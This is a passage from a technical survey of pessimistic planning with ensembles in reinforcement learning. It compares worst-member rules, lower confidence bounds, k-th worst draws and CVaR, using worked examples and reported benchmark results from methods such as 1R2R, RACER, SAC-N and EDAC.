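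5. Misleading observations could temporarily make the true environment, and with it the doomed copy, look improbable. The chance that the true environment's probability ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c, and this gives the bound.

Nobody has to describe E in advance or recognise it when it happens. If the mentor would never cause some catastrophe, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't either. But the theorem also applies to good events, so the agent also avoids unprecedented events that would have been beneficial.

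Cohen and Hutter also prove that, despite this caution, the agent's policy gets at least as much reward in the long run as the mentor's would, and the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin between an action that gives a reward of 1 and an action that gives 0.5. For any value of β, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time. These results hold in the limit and do not show how long the agent needs to get there.

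The assumptions are strong. The true environment must be in the agent's class of world models, and the mentor's policy must be in its class of mentor models. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and the rewards the agent actually receives must stay above a fixed positive minimum. The class of world models must also contain every model that a program can run within set limits of time and memory, and checking whether E has happened must fit within similar limits. Without this last condition, the doomed copy might be missing from the class.

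Including so many models makes the assumption about the true environment plausible, but it also makes the agent impractical. If the doomed copy has a prior probability of one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires β = 0.99999999. Letting the mentor make all the decisions at first can help, since it may raise the probability of the true environment before the agent takes over. Planning is an even bigger obstacle, because the algorithm in the paper's appendix examines every possible history up to its planning horizon. To estimate values to within 0.01 with a discount factor of 0.99, it has to look 459 steps ahead. Even with only two actions and two possible rewards, that means about 10²⁷⁶ histories.

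Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of these properties. A small ensemble is a poor candidate, because the proof needs, for every event the agent should avoid, a copy of a world model altered to predict zero reward forever after that event. Networks trained to fit the same past outcomes are unlikely to include one that makes this prediction about a particular untried action.

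### Using the k-th worst draw

Guo and colleagues soften the minimum instead of shrinking the set. They start from a belief, meaning a probability distribution over possible transition models for each state and action. At each step of a rollout, they draw N candidate models from this belief, rank them by the value expected to follow, and continue with the k-th worst. (In this method N counts the draws, not the members, and k is a rank, not the multiplier in the LCB.) The value Q of taking action a in state s satisfies

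Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[k-th lowest of V(1), …, V(N)]

V(i) is the average of Q over the next states that candidate i predicts and the actions that the policy then takes. E is the average over the random draws. The right-hand side is the backup operator. Applying it repeatedly to any initial guess for Q leads to the same solution, because each application shrinks the difference between any two guesses to at most γ times its previous size.

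Because the method ranks candidates by value, disagreement about the next state costs nothing unless it affects the return.

The effect of k is visible if the rule is applied just once, to the returns of plans A to D. With ten draws from five equally likely members, the expected scores are:

| Plan | Worst member | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 10.7 |
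| C | 5 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 11.8 |
| D | 11 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |

At k = 2, C scores 5 only if the low member turns up at least twice in ten draws, which happens 62% of the time. At k = 3, it must turn up at least three times, and the probability drops to 32%, which is enough to move C from last place to first.

Guo and colleagues prove that choosing the k-th worst draw is equivalent to planning normally with a different belief. Let F be the share of the original belief that ranks below a given model. The new belief multiplies that model's probability by a factor proportional to

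F^(k − 1) × (1 − F)^(N − k)

The formula follows because, for a model to be the k-th worst of N, k − 1 draws must rank below it and N − k above it. The factor peaks at F = (k − 1)/(N − 1). With N = 10 and k = 2, the settings in the main experiments, the peak is at 1/9, so models near the 11th percentile gain the most weight. A median model gets about a twentieth of the peak factor. All models except those at the very extremes therefore keep some weight, and which ones gain weight depends on the policy. This answers both of Guo and colleagues' objections to robust planning.

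A monotonicity theorem describes how the two settings work. Raising N with k fixed can only lower the values, and raising k with N fixed can only raise them. The extremes are familiar rules:

- With N = k = 1, the planner samples from the original belief, as PETS does in the variant that draws a new member at each step.
- If N grows without limit and k stays at 1, only the worst model in the belief counts. For an ensemble, this is the worst-member rule applied afresh at every step.
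- If k grows in proportion to N, so that (k − 1)/(N − 1) stays at δ, only the model at the δ-quantile counts.

Softening removes the guarantee that the estimated return is not too high. Even if the true environment is one of the models, the k-th worst draw can have a higher return than the true environment.

Guo and colleagues used a uniform distribution over 100 networks as the belief. They tested the method on 18 D4RL datasets with the same settings throughout, and it scored 88.2 on average, where 100 is the level of an expert policy. MOReL averaged 65.1, and RAMBO, which is based directly on robust Markov decision processes, averaged 68.0. The closest competitor was EDAC, which has no world model and averaged 85.2 with settings tuned for each task. These methods differ in many ways, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the k-th worst rule. Later methods have caught up. On the 12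 datasets that Ni and colleagues also used, Guo and colleagues' method scored 79.9 on average, compared with 83.6 for the best method in the 2025 comparison and 80.1 for Ni and colleagues' own method, which averages over models without any pessimism.

Changing only k gives better evidence about softening. The next table shows the real score on three datasets from moderately skilled policies, with the method's pessimistic estimate in brackets.

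| Ten draws | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 106.2 (91.6) | 82.6 (33.3) | 70.7 (63.1) |
| k = 2 | 106.8 (105.2) | 94.2 (77.2) | 75.6 (67.3) |
| k = 3 | 90.8 (106.6) | 105.1 (82.5) | 77.3 (70.1) |

Taking the worst of the ten draws was too cautious on Walker2d, where it underestimated the policy's score by 49 points and produced the weakest of the three policies. Moving to k = 3 raised the real score on Walker2d by more than 22 points and helped a little on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, the same change lowered the real score by about 15 points and made results vary widely between runs. It also left the estimate, which was meant to be pessimistic, 16 points too high.

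## Conditional value at risk over sampled rollouts

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) also softens the minimum, by averaging the worst fraction α of outcomes. With five predictions and α = 0.4, it is the mean of the lowest two, so plan C scores (5 + 15)/2 = 10.

| Plan | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
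| C | 5 | 10 | 11.7 | 12.5 | 13 |
| D | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 13 |

For five members, α = 0.2 gives the worst-member rule and α = 1 gives the mean. At α = 0.4, D comes first and the other three tie. At α = 0.6, C overtakes D because C's high predictions now outweigh its low one. D's single prediction of 21 does not affect its score until α exceeds 0.8, so below that level a planner gains nothing by searching for plans whose value one member greatly overestimates. Like k in the lower confidence bound, α has no units.

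Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, give the general definition for a return R:

CVaR = (1/α) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 0 to α

Here q(u) is the u-quantile, the smallest value that R stays at or below with probability at least u. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) shows that if R is normal, its CVaR is its mean minus a constant times its standard deviation. The constant is 0.97 for α = 0.4 and 1.75 for α = 0.1. For normal returns, CVaR therefore ranks plans the same way a lower confidence bound does. The two rules differ when returns are lopsided, as they are for C and D.

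### Computing CVaR from rollouts

A planner can compute the score in four steps:

1. Run the plan M times in each of the N members and put all the returns in one list of length n = N × M.
2. Sort the list from lowest to highest.
3. Add up the lowest α × n returns. If α × n is not a whole number, include the matching fraction of the next return.
4. Divide the sum by α × n.

For plan C with α = 0.5, step 3 covers two and a half returns, so the score is (5 + 15 + 0.5 × 15)/2.5 = 11.

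Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that needs no sorting. They wrote it for financial losses. For returns, it becomes

CVaR = max over c of { c − (1/α) × E[max(c − R, 0)] }

The formula takes a trial threshold c and subtracts the average shortfall of R below c, divided by α. Raising c slightly increases the first term by the same amount, and increases the average shortfall by that amount times the probability that R is below c. The expression therefore rises until this probability reaches α, so the best c is the α-quantile. For plan C with α = 0.4, c = 15 gives 15 − (1/0.4) × 2 = 10, while c = 10 gives 7.5.

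Sorting a few dozen returns takes almost no time, so a sampling planner has little use for the formula. It is more useful with a gradient-based optimiser, which can adjust c and the plan together. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that this joint search finds the best decision if the loss is a convex function of the decision, but losses computed from neural network rollouts are generally not convex in the plan.

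Papers define α differently. For Rockafellar and Uryasev, a level of 0.95 refers to the worst 5% of losses, and some later work on robots uses the same convention. Below, α is the fraction of outcomes that the average includes.

### Monotonicity and the worst permitted reweighting

If every member's prediction for one plan is at least as high as its prediction for another, then the first plan's lowest prediction is at least as high as the second plan's lowest. The same holds for the second-lowest predictions, and so on. The average of the worst few must therefore also be at least as high for the first plan. This is why CVaR cannot rank A above D, although the lower confidence bound and the variance penalty did.

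In its dual form, CVaR is the lowest mean an opponent can achieve by changing the probabilities of the outcomes without multiplying any of them by more than 1/α. With five equally likely members and α = 0.4, the opponent can give each member a probability of at most 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. For plan C, the opponent puts half the probability on the prediction of 5 and the other half on a prediction of 15, which gives 10 again. *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (Ang, Sun and Yao, 2015) describes the general result that every risk measure meeting a standard list of requirements, including monotonicity, is a worst-case mean over some set of reweightings.

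The dual form shows how strongly CVaR emphasises rare failures. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), which trains a motion planner against an adversarial world model, derives the weights for two possible outcomes. If the worse outcome has probability p below α, its weight rises from p to p/α. With α = 0.2, a crash with a 5% probability gets 25% of the weight in the score.

The reweighting also connects CVaR to robust planning. If one of the members is correct, but the equal weights understate its probability by a factor of up to 1/α, then CVaR over the members' average returns is no higher than the plan's expected return under the correct probabilities. But only sampled outcomes can be reweighted, so if no rollout contains a fall, the planner will not be cautious about falling at any α.

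### Pooled returns and member averages

The recipe above pools all the returns. A designer could instead average the returns within each member and then compute CVaR over the N averages. Both versions are called CVaR over an ensemble, but they can rank plans differently.

Suppose all five members predict that plan E will return 15 with probability 0.8 and 5 with probability 0.2, so every member's average is 13. For plan C, four members predict a return of 15 with certainty, and the fifth predicts 5 with certainty. In the pooled lists, both plans have 80% of their returns at 15 and 20% at 5.

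| Score at α = 0.4 | Plan E | Plan C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all returns | 13 | 13 |
| CVaR of the pooled returns | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR of the members' averages | 13 | 10 |
| Mean of the members' own CVaRs | 10 | 13 |

Pooled CVaR treats a known gamble and a disagreement alike, while CVaR over member averages penalises only the disagreement. The last row computes CVaR inside each member before averaging, so it penalises only the gamble. Stachowicz and Levine (2024) prove in *RACER* that pooled CVaR is never higher than this last score. The gap comes from differences between the members, and is 0 for E and 3 for C.

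Pooling makes sense when the agent has only one attempt and a bad outcome does the same harm whatever its cause. If a surgical robot cuts an artery, the patient is harmed just as much whether or not the models agreed on the odds. Member averages suit an agent that will repeat a task many times and wants a high total. A hundred runs of plan E will average about 13, but a hundred runs of plan C will all return 15 or all return 5, depending on which members are right, so repetition does not even out plan C's risk. Member averages also fit the ensemble's original purpose of detecting unreliable predictions, whereas pooled CVaR gives up some expected return to avoid randomness even when the models are accurate.

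Member averages need more rollouts. With four per member, as in PETS, some members will get more bad returns than others by chance. Plan E would then score about 11.4 on average instead of 13, although the members agree completely. With 100 rollouts per member, it would score about 12.7. The pooled score of E is already close to 10 with four rollouts per member.

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016), an early method, mixes the two designs. It trains a policy on a collection of physics simulators that differ in properties such as body mass and ground friction. Its stated objective is CVaR over the simulators' expected returns, which is the design with member averages. But its algorithm draws 240 simulators, runs one rollout in each, and updates the policy on the worst 10% of those rollouts. A rollout can be among the worst because its simulator is difficult or because of bad luck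 during the rollout, so in practice the algorithm pools both kinds of uncertainty.

The approach still made the policy much more reliable. Rajeswaran and colleagues tested it on the one-legged Hopper across a grid of physical properties:

| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average properties | 1,710 | 414 |
| All rollouts (α = 1) | 3,224 | 1,354 |
| Worst 10% (α = 0.1) | 3,063 | 2,848 |
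| Worst 5% (α = 0.05) | 2,889 | 2,633 |

Training on the worst 10% of rollouts lowered the mean return by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile. Training on the worst 5% instead made both lower than with the worst 10%. Training was unstable when α was small from the start, so the policy trained on all rollouts for the first 100 of 200 rounds. The policy still worked across a range of body masses when every training simulator had the same mass, though less well than when the mass varied in training. These simulators all used the correct equations of motion and differed only in a few parameters, whereas an ensemble of learned networks can be wrong in many more ways.

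### 1R2R and risk at every step

*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) applies the pooled idea to offline reinforcement learning. Its method, 1R2R, is meant to make a policy avoid poor outcomes, whether they come from unfamiliar states or from randomness in the environment. It applies CVaR at each step of a rollout rather than to the return of the whole rollout.

The method starts by turning the ensemble into a single Bayesian model. As in Ni and colleagues' method, the members stand for equally likely environments. The probability of a next state s′ is the average of the probabilities that the members give it:

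T̄(s′ | s, a) = [T₁(s′ | s, a) + … + T_N(s′ | s, a)] / N

Sampling from this model means picking a member at random and drawing a next state from that member's prediction. Rigter and colleagues trained seven networks and kept the five that predicted held-out data best. Each network predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward.

The method then generates imagined data as follows:

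1. Start from a state in the dataset and let the current policy choose an action.
2. Draw ten candidate next states from the Bayesian model.
3. Rank the candidates by the learner's current estimate of the return that would follow.
4. Change their probabilities in the way that lowers the average value most, without multiplying any probability by more than 1/α.
5. Draw one candidate with these new probabilities, record the step as training data, and continue from there. A rollout lasts one or five steps.
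6. Update the policy and its value estimates with an ordinary learning algorithm, using half real and half imagined data.

With α = 0.9, step 4 removes the best of the ten candidates and gives the others equal probability. With α = 0.5, it keeps only the worst five. The learning algorithm needs no penalty term, because the imagined data are already pessimistic.

Guo and colleagues' k-th worst rule also reweights by value, but it ranks models by their average value over possible next states, which removes most of the environment's own randomness. 1R2R ranks individual next states, so a candidate can rank low because its ensemble member predicts low-value next states or because the draw was unlucky.

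Rigter and colleagues illustrate the effect with a one-step task in which the reward is the value of the next state. An ordinary learner chooses an action far outside the data, where the ensemble happens to predict high rewards. Within the data, the action 0.4 has the highest average reward, but its outcomes vary widely. With α = 0.1, the risk-averse learner rejects both actions and chooses −0.35, whose outcomes vary less.

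Their main proposition makes this exact for a simple case. It assumes that the state is a single number and that each member predicts a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_A, the aleatoric part. The members' means are themselves normally distributed around μ₀ with standard deviation σ_E, the epistemic part. The value of the next state changes by K for each unit of state. A next state drawn from the ensemble is then the sum of two independent normal deviations, so its variance is σ_A² + σ_E², and

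CVaR = V(μ₀) − c(α) × |K| × √(σ_A² + σ_E²)

V(μ₀) is the value of the average predicted state. The constant c(α) is the same as for any normally distributed return, about 0.2 for α = 0.9 and 0.8 for α = 0.5. Increasing either kind of uncertainty lowers the score.

The factor K converts disagreement about states into a loss of return, as Guo and colleagues' ranking by value also does. This conversion caused trouble for MOPO. A drawback of the square root is that the method reacts weakly to small disagreements between the models when the environment is noisy. If σ_A is 0, raising σ_E from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the root, but if σ_A is 3, the same increase adds only 0.16.

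Yoo and Woo (2025), in *Model Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that 1R2R has guarantees only for normally distributed transitions. Their objection holds for the formula, but the reweighting in step 4 works on any list of candidates. The more practical problem is that each network can predict only a normal distribution. If a robot could either cross a ledge or fall off it, a single network will predict a spread of states in between, and the reweighting cannot recover the two outcomes.

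Rigter and colleagues compared average scores on the D4RL benchmark, where about 100 corresponds to an expert. On data from moderately skilled policies, 1R2R with CVaR scored 74.5 for HalfCheetah, 80.2 for Hopper and 63.9 for Walker2d. MOPO scored 42.3, 28.0 and 17.8 on the same data, while RAMBO, the robust method, scored 77.6, 92.8 and 86.9. Without risk aversion, 1R2R's training diverged on the random-policy datasets for Hopper and Walker2d, the two robots that can fall over. On data from a Hopper policy still in training, removing risk aversion lowered the score from 92.9 to 55.3. The D4RL environments are deterministic, so the benefit of risk aversion must come from avoiding model error.

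Two tasks with random dynamics help separate the kinds of uncertainty. In one, the agent must exchange currency before a deadline while the rate fluctuates. In the other, it chooses doses of two HIV drugs whose effectiveness varies. The next table gives average scores and, in brackets, the average over the worst 10% of runs.

| Method | Currency | HIV treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 78.8 (64.0) | 73.5 (53.9) |
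| 1R2R without risk aversion | 99.7 (31.4) | 56.7 (41.2) |
| 1R2R with a single model | 80.1 (61.3) | 64.3 (47.3) |
| RAMBO | 99.6 (28.7) | 73.3 (52.5) |

In the currency task, risk aversion doubled the score in the worst runs but lowered the average by about 21 points. A single model did almost as well as the ensemble, so nearly all of this effect came from avoiding the fluctuating rate rather than from model disagreement. In the HIV task, RAMBO matched 1R2R on both measures, although it has no aversion to randomness.

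Rigter and colleagues also tested Hopper and Walker2d with random pushes of two strengths. The following scores are for the worst 10% of runs, averaged over the four combinations of robot and strength. CQL is a cautious learner that doesn't use a world model.

| Source of the data | 1R2R | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately skilled policy | 31.2 | 36.8 |
| Policy still in training | 42.9 | 31.5 |
| Mix of moderate and expert policies | 36.6 | 58.9 |

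1R2R did best on the varied data collected by a policy during training, where it scored 31.2 without risk aversion. It did worst relative to CQL on the mixed data. Rigter and colleagues point to earlier findings that model-based methods struggle with such data.

They conclude that risk aversion alone is enough to keep a policy near the data, but one of their tests weakens this claim. When they trained only on imagined data, the average score in the worst runs on the six noisy Walker2d datasets fell from 28.5 to 7.2, so much of the performance depends on the real data in step 6. They also chose α and the rollout length for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, which an offline user cannot do.

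### Ensembles of value distributions

RACER applies pooled CVaR without a world model. Stachowicz and Levine train several networks that each predict the probability distribution of the return from a state and an action. They average these distributions and train the policy to maximise the CVaR of the average. The method also starts with a low speed limit and raises it only as the predicted risk allows.

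In one simulated drive, only one network predicted a rollover shortly before it happened. The mean of the combined distribution stayed high, but its CVaR for the worst 10% dropped immediately. In simulation on flat ground, RACER rolled the car over 69 times during training, compared with 287 times for a standard learner, and reached a higher final speed (6.8 versus 5.9 metres per second). Without the components that represent epistemic uncertainty, RACER rolled the car over 122 times. On a real one-tenth-scale car, RACER had two failures and the standard learner had four.

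Yoo and Woo instead consider every return distribution within a certain distance of the most pessimistic network's prediction, and score an action by the worst CVaR among them. The distance grows with the disagreement between the networks, so a gamble whose odds they agree on is scored by its ordinary CVaR, and disagreement lowers the score. In finance and driving tasks, this reduced risk by 11% to 19% compared with the best earlier risk-sensitive method.

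### CVaR inside planners

A sampling planner can use CVaR by changing only how it scores candidates. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) did this with PETS in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*. Their agent first trains its ensemble in several harmless environments, such as simulated carts balancing poles of different lengths. It then enters a new environment, where it scores each action sequence by the worst half of its pooled rollouts. Because the agent does not know which environment it has entered, the rollouts vary widely at first. As new data narrow the predictions, the penalty for spread shrinks and the agent becomes less cautious without any change to α. Zhang and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty for the predicted probability of a catastrophe. Across four tasks, their approach earned more reward with fewer failures than the methods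 they compared it with.

A test with a recent latent world model found no such benefit. In *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026) added a small network to a deterministic model so that it could produce eight different futures for each plan. All candidates in a search round shared the same random numbers, which kept luck from favouring one over another. Averaged over nine tasks, the planner succeeded 60.0% of the time when it scored plans by the mean and 58.1% when it used CVaR. Their full method, which keeps the mean but also lets a plan branch on what the agent will observe, reached 66.8%.

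CVaR was slightly better on two tasks in which a floor could collapse, and fell furthest behind on two tasks that involved pushing a block near a pit. Two features of the test probably explain why it did not help more. Crossing a hazard typically failed half the time, and the score counted the rest of the episode against each failure, so the mean already favoured a detour. On one of the pushing tasks, the planner also did not look far enough ahead to complete the safe route, so avoiding the pit rarely led to success. All eight futures came from one model, so the comparison concerns known randomness and provides no evidence about disagreement between ensemble members.

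*RCSP* (2026) comes closer to the ensemble case. A robot navigating among moving obstacles uses several models of how the scene may develop and weights each by its probability given the observations. The planner computes CVaR over scenarios drawn from this weighted mixture. With enough scenarios, the estimate is close to the mixture's true CVaR for every candidate command at once, so it stays accurate for whichever command the search selects. The guarantee covers only sampling error and does not extend to the real environment if the models are wrong.

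## How the rules behave with only a few members

World models take a lot of compute to train and run, so many planners use ensembles of five or fewer members. The four rules are similar in ensembles this small. With two members, the predictions are m̄ − s and m̄ + s, so the worst-member rule is an LCB with k = 1. CVaR over the members' averages equals the minimum if α is at most 0.5, and for larger α it is an LCB with k = (1 − α)/α. The variance penalty subtracts s² rather than s from m̄.

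With N members, CVaR over the averages equals the minimum whenever α is at most 1/N. Lowering α from 0.2 to 0.05 therefore changes nothing in an ensemble of five. At α = 0.05, CVaR differs from the worst-member rule only if there are more than 20 members.

### The worst-member rule as a lower confidence bound

Suppose that the members' predictions for a plan are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The lowest of the N predictions is then, on average,

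μ − c(N) × σ

where c(N) is 0.56 for two members, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, use an approximation:

c(N) ≈ Φ⁻¹[(N − π/8)/(N − π/4 + 1)]

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For five members, the approximation gives 1.19.

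The worst-member rule therefore behaves like an LCB whose caution depends on N. The next table compares it with two rules with a fixed constant. The middle columns show how many σ each rule subtracts from μ on average.

| Members | Worst member | CVaR (α = 0.2) | LCB (k = 1) | Correlation of worst member with matched LCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
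| 10 | 1.54 | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.39 | 0.99 | 0.48 |

For the last column, k is chosen so that the LCB subtracts as much on average as the worst-member rule (k = 1.38 for five members). The correlation shows how closely the two scores move together when new ensembles score the same plan. The scores are nearly interchangeable with five members, but with a hundred, the minimum depends mostly on one extreme prediction, while the LCB uses all of them.

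As N grows, the penalties for CVaR and the LCB level off at 1.40σ and 1σ, but the worst-member penalty keeps growing. Enlarging the ensemble to get better estimates therefore also makes a worst-member planner more cautious.

The LCB subtracts less than 1σ in small ensembles because s, which divides by N, tends to underestimate σ. *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2023) avoids this dependence on N by penalising the average absolute difference between pairs of members, which for normal predictions averages 1.13σ at any N. With two members and a weight of 0.5, the penalised score is the minimum of the two predictions. With more members and the same weight, it is the average of the lower prediction in each pair, so five members can give the same average penalty as two. Plans A to D then score 10, 11, 11 and 11, so D ranks above A, as monotonicity requires,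 but B, C and D tie.

### Limits that hold for any distribution

For any N predictions, normal or not, the lowest one satisfies

m̄ − √(N − 1) × s ≤ minimum ≤ m̄ − s/√(N − 1)

Plan C is at the lower limit, since 13 − 2 × 4 = 5, and Plan D is at the upper limit, since 13 − 4/2 = 11.

The lower limit has a short proof. If the lowest prediction is d below the mean, the other N − 1 deviations must add up to d. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, so N × s² is at least d² + d²/(N − 1). Therefore, d is at most √(N − 1) × s.

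In a small ensemble, the mean and spread limit the minimum to a narrow range. With five members, the minimum is always between 0.5 and 2 spreads below the mean, while with a hundred it can be anywhere from 0.1 to 9.9 spreads below.

Applying the same argument to the worst fraction α of outcomes gives

CVaR ≥ m̄ − √((1 − α)/α) × s

The multiplier is 1 for α = 0.5, 2 for α = 0.2 and 3 for α = 0.1. When α = 1/N, the lower limit on CVaR is the same as the lower limit on the minimum. For plan C with α = 0.4, the limit is 8.1 and the actual CVaR is 10.

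An LCB with k = 2 is therefore never higher than CVaR with α = 0.2, whatever the distribution. But the LCB can be far too low. For example, it gives D a score of 5, although no member predicts less than 11.

### Noise in the estimated spread

Five predictions give only a rough estimate of σ. If the members' predictions are normally distributed, the usual estimate, which divides by N − 1 to correct the bias in the variance, is typically off by about a third. The spread s falls between 0.38σ and 1.38σ in 90% of cases. Reducing the typical error to 10% takes about 50 members. The variance penalty is affected more, because squaring roughly doubles a small relative error. With five members, its estimate of σ² is typically off by about 70%.

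The LCB's probabilities of 84% at k = 1 and 98% at k = 2 assume that the mean and standard deviation are known. If both are estimated from five members, and the true return is a sixth draw from the same normal distribution, this noise lowers the probabilities to 77% and 91%.

Under the worst-member rule with five members, the true return falls below every prediction one time in six. This assumes that the true return is exchangeable with the predictions, meaning that each of the six values is equally likely to be the lowest, but it does not require a normal distribution. Reducing the chance to one in twenty takes 19 members, and one in a hundred takes 99. Exchangeability is an optimistic assumption, since members with a shared error can all overrate the same plan.

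These probabilities apply to a plan chosen in advance. A planner instead searches for the plan with the highest score, and a plan can score highly because the members happen to agree on it. In the earlier example, every plan would earn 10 and each member's error has a standard deviation of 2. Suppose a planner compares 300 of these plans using five independent members and an LCB with k = 1. The spread averages 1.7 across all the plans but only about 0.9 for the highest-scoring one. That plan's score averages 11.3, which is 1.3 points too high even though the LCB is meant to be cautious.

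Increasing k lowers the scores, but it also makes the choice of plan depend more on chance agreement between members. The worst-member rule has a similar problem, and its highest score among the 300 plans averages 11.1.

Some plans have a smaller true σ than others, often because they stay close to the data. A small spread may reflect a smaller σ or may be luck, and five predictions are too few to tell which.

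### More rollouts do not replace more members

Running more rollouts in the same five members makes each member's average more precise, but there are still only five averages. Suppose that the members' true averages for a plan vary with a standard deviation of 2, and that rollouts within one member also vary with a standard deviation of 2. With M rollouts per member, the variance of the overall mean is

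2²/N + 2²/(N × M)

Only the second term shrinks as M grows. The next table gives the resulting standard error, measured from the mean of an infinitely large ensemble.

| Members | Rollouts per member | Total rollouts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.45 |

Twenty members with one rollout each give a better estimate than five members with 200 each and use a fiftieth of the planning compute, though training twenty members takes more compute. Treating the thousand returns from five members as independent would give a standard error of less than 0.1, but the actual standard error is 0.9.

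Pooled CVaR can give the same false impression of precision. With a thousand returns, α = 0.01 averages the ten lowest, which seems like enough to estimate a rare outcome. But if returns vary much more between members than within each one, all ten will come from the most pessimistic member. They then indicate how badly the plan could go if that member is right, but not what a sixth or a hundredth member would have predicted.

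### Ensembles of up to 500 critics

The largest ensembles in offline reinforcement learning consist of critics, not world models. A critic is a network that predicts the return that will follow a given state and action, often called the Q-value. Critics take less compute to run than world models because they need no rollouts, so researchers could test much larger ensembles of them.

An and colleagues extended soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learner that uses the lower of two critics' predictions, to SAC-N, which uses the lowest of N. They used 10 critics for HalfCheetah, 20 for most Walker2d datasets and 200 to 500 for Hopper. On Hopper data from a moderately skilled policy, SAC scored 0.8 with two critics and SAC-N scored 100.3 with 500. But five or fewer critics were enough on data recorded while a policy was still training, which tend to cover a wider range of behaviour.

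Going from 2 to 500 critics raises c(N) from 0.56 to 3.04, so part of the benefit may come simply from greater caution. If that were all, a small ensemble with a larger k should work as well. An and colleagues found another reason why small ensembles fail. Near an action in the data, the critics agree about the value, and they may also agree about how it changes as the action changes. For an action a small distance x away,

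variance of predictions ≈ x² × variance of the critics' slopes in that direction

If the slopes are nearly equal, the spread stays close to zero even though the data contain no information about the new action. Multiplying such a small spread by any reasonable k still gives too small a penalty.

Their second method, EDAC, trains the critics to have different slopes. With 50 critics on the same Hopper data, it scored 101.6, compared with 7.3 for 50 critics without this extra training. Across the 18 D4RL datasets, EDAC averaged 85.2 with at most 50 critics, while SAC-N averaged 84.5 with up to 500. But on data from a random Hopper policy, the same amount of diversity training lowered the score from 25.3 to 6.7.

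Adding critics can also make an already cautious method worse. When An and colleagues increased the number of critics in CQL, which separately penalises actions outside the data, from 2 to 100, its score dropped from 61.9 to 43.7 on Hopper data collected by a moderately skilled policy. We would expect this drop if a larger N makes the minimum more pessimistic.

*Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2022) reduced the number of critics by changing how the critics are trained. Its method, LB-SAC, uses 10,000 examples per update instead of 256 and a learning rate about six times higher. LB-SAC needed at most 50 critics and averaged 93.4 on nine datasets, the same as EDAC and slightly above SAC-N's 92.6. Its largest memory requirement was still 5.4 gigabytes, compared with 5.1 for SAC-N, because large batches also take memory.

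The large batches work by speeding up a change that happens anyway. During training, the critics' spread on random actions keeps growing relative to their spread on actions in the data. In tests on two datasets, SAC-N with the same number of critics reached the same ratio, but much later in a run of ten million updates. The spread depends on the data and on how long and how fast the members train, so a value of k tuned for one training schedule may be wrong for another.

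The moderately skilled Hopper data were an exception, as 50 critics did not give competitive results even with large batches. Twenty-five were enough once Nikulin and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each network. But on the corresponding HalfCheetah data, the same change made the policy too cautious and lowered the score by almost ten points.

A planner that scores complete plans may not need hundreds of members. SAC-N takes a new minimum at every training update, so its pessimism can build up over many steps.

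Adding members can also directly hurt performance, as Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) show in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They tuned language models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, trained each member on a separate part of the data, and combined the members with a worst-case rule. They recommend, on theoretical grounds, the smallest ensemble that still makes the estimates reliably pessimistic, because the bound on estimation error grows with the number of members. In the experiments, two members were enough for each of the two 7-billion-parameter models, and three were enough for the 8-billion-parameter model. Adding more made both 7-billion-parameter models worse because each member had less data. World-model ensembles avoid this particular problem if every member trains on a full-sized sample.

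### Calibrating caution instead of adding members

If the spread is too small by a roughly constant factor, a designer can correct it with a larger k instead of more members. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, call a model calibrated if, with high probability, for every state and action at once, the true next state is within a known multiple of the model's standard deviation from its mean prediction. They note that neural networks are not calibrated in general, but designers can recalibrate them. Held-out data can supply the multiple, but only for situations that resemble the data.

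Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine an adjustable penalty with the worst-member rule. They subtract a multiple of the spread from the values used to train the critics, and use the lowest critic when improving the policy. Applying the penalty only to recorded actions did not control the critics' errors on other actions, so they also train the critics on actions chosen by the current policy, with a penalty that starts large and shrinks as the estimates improve.

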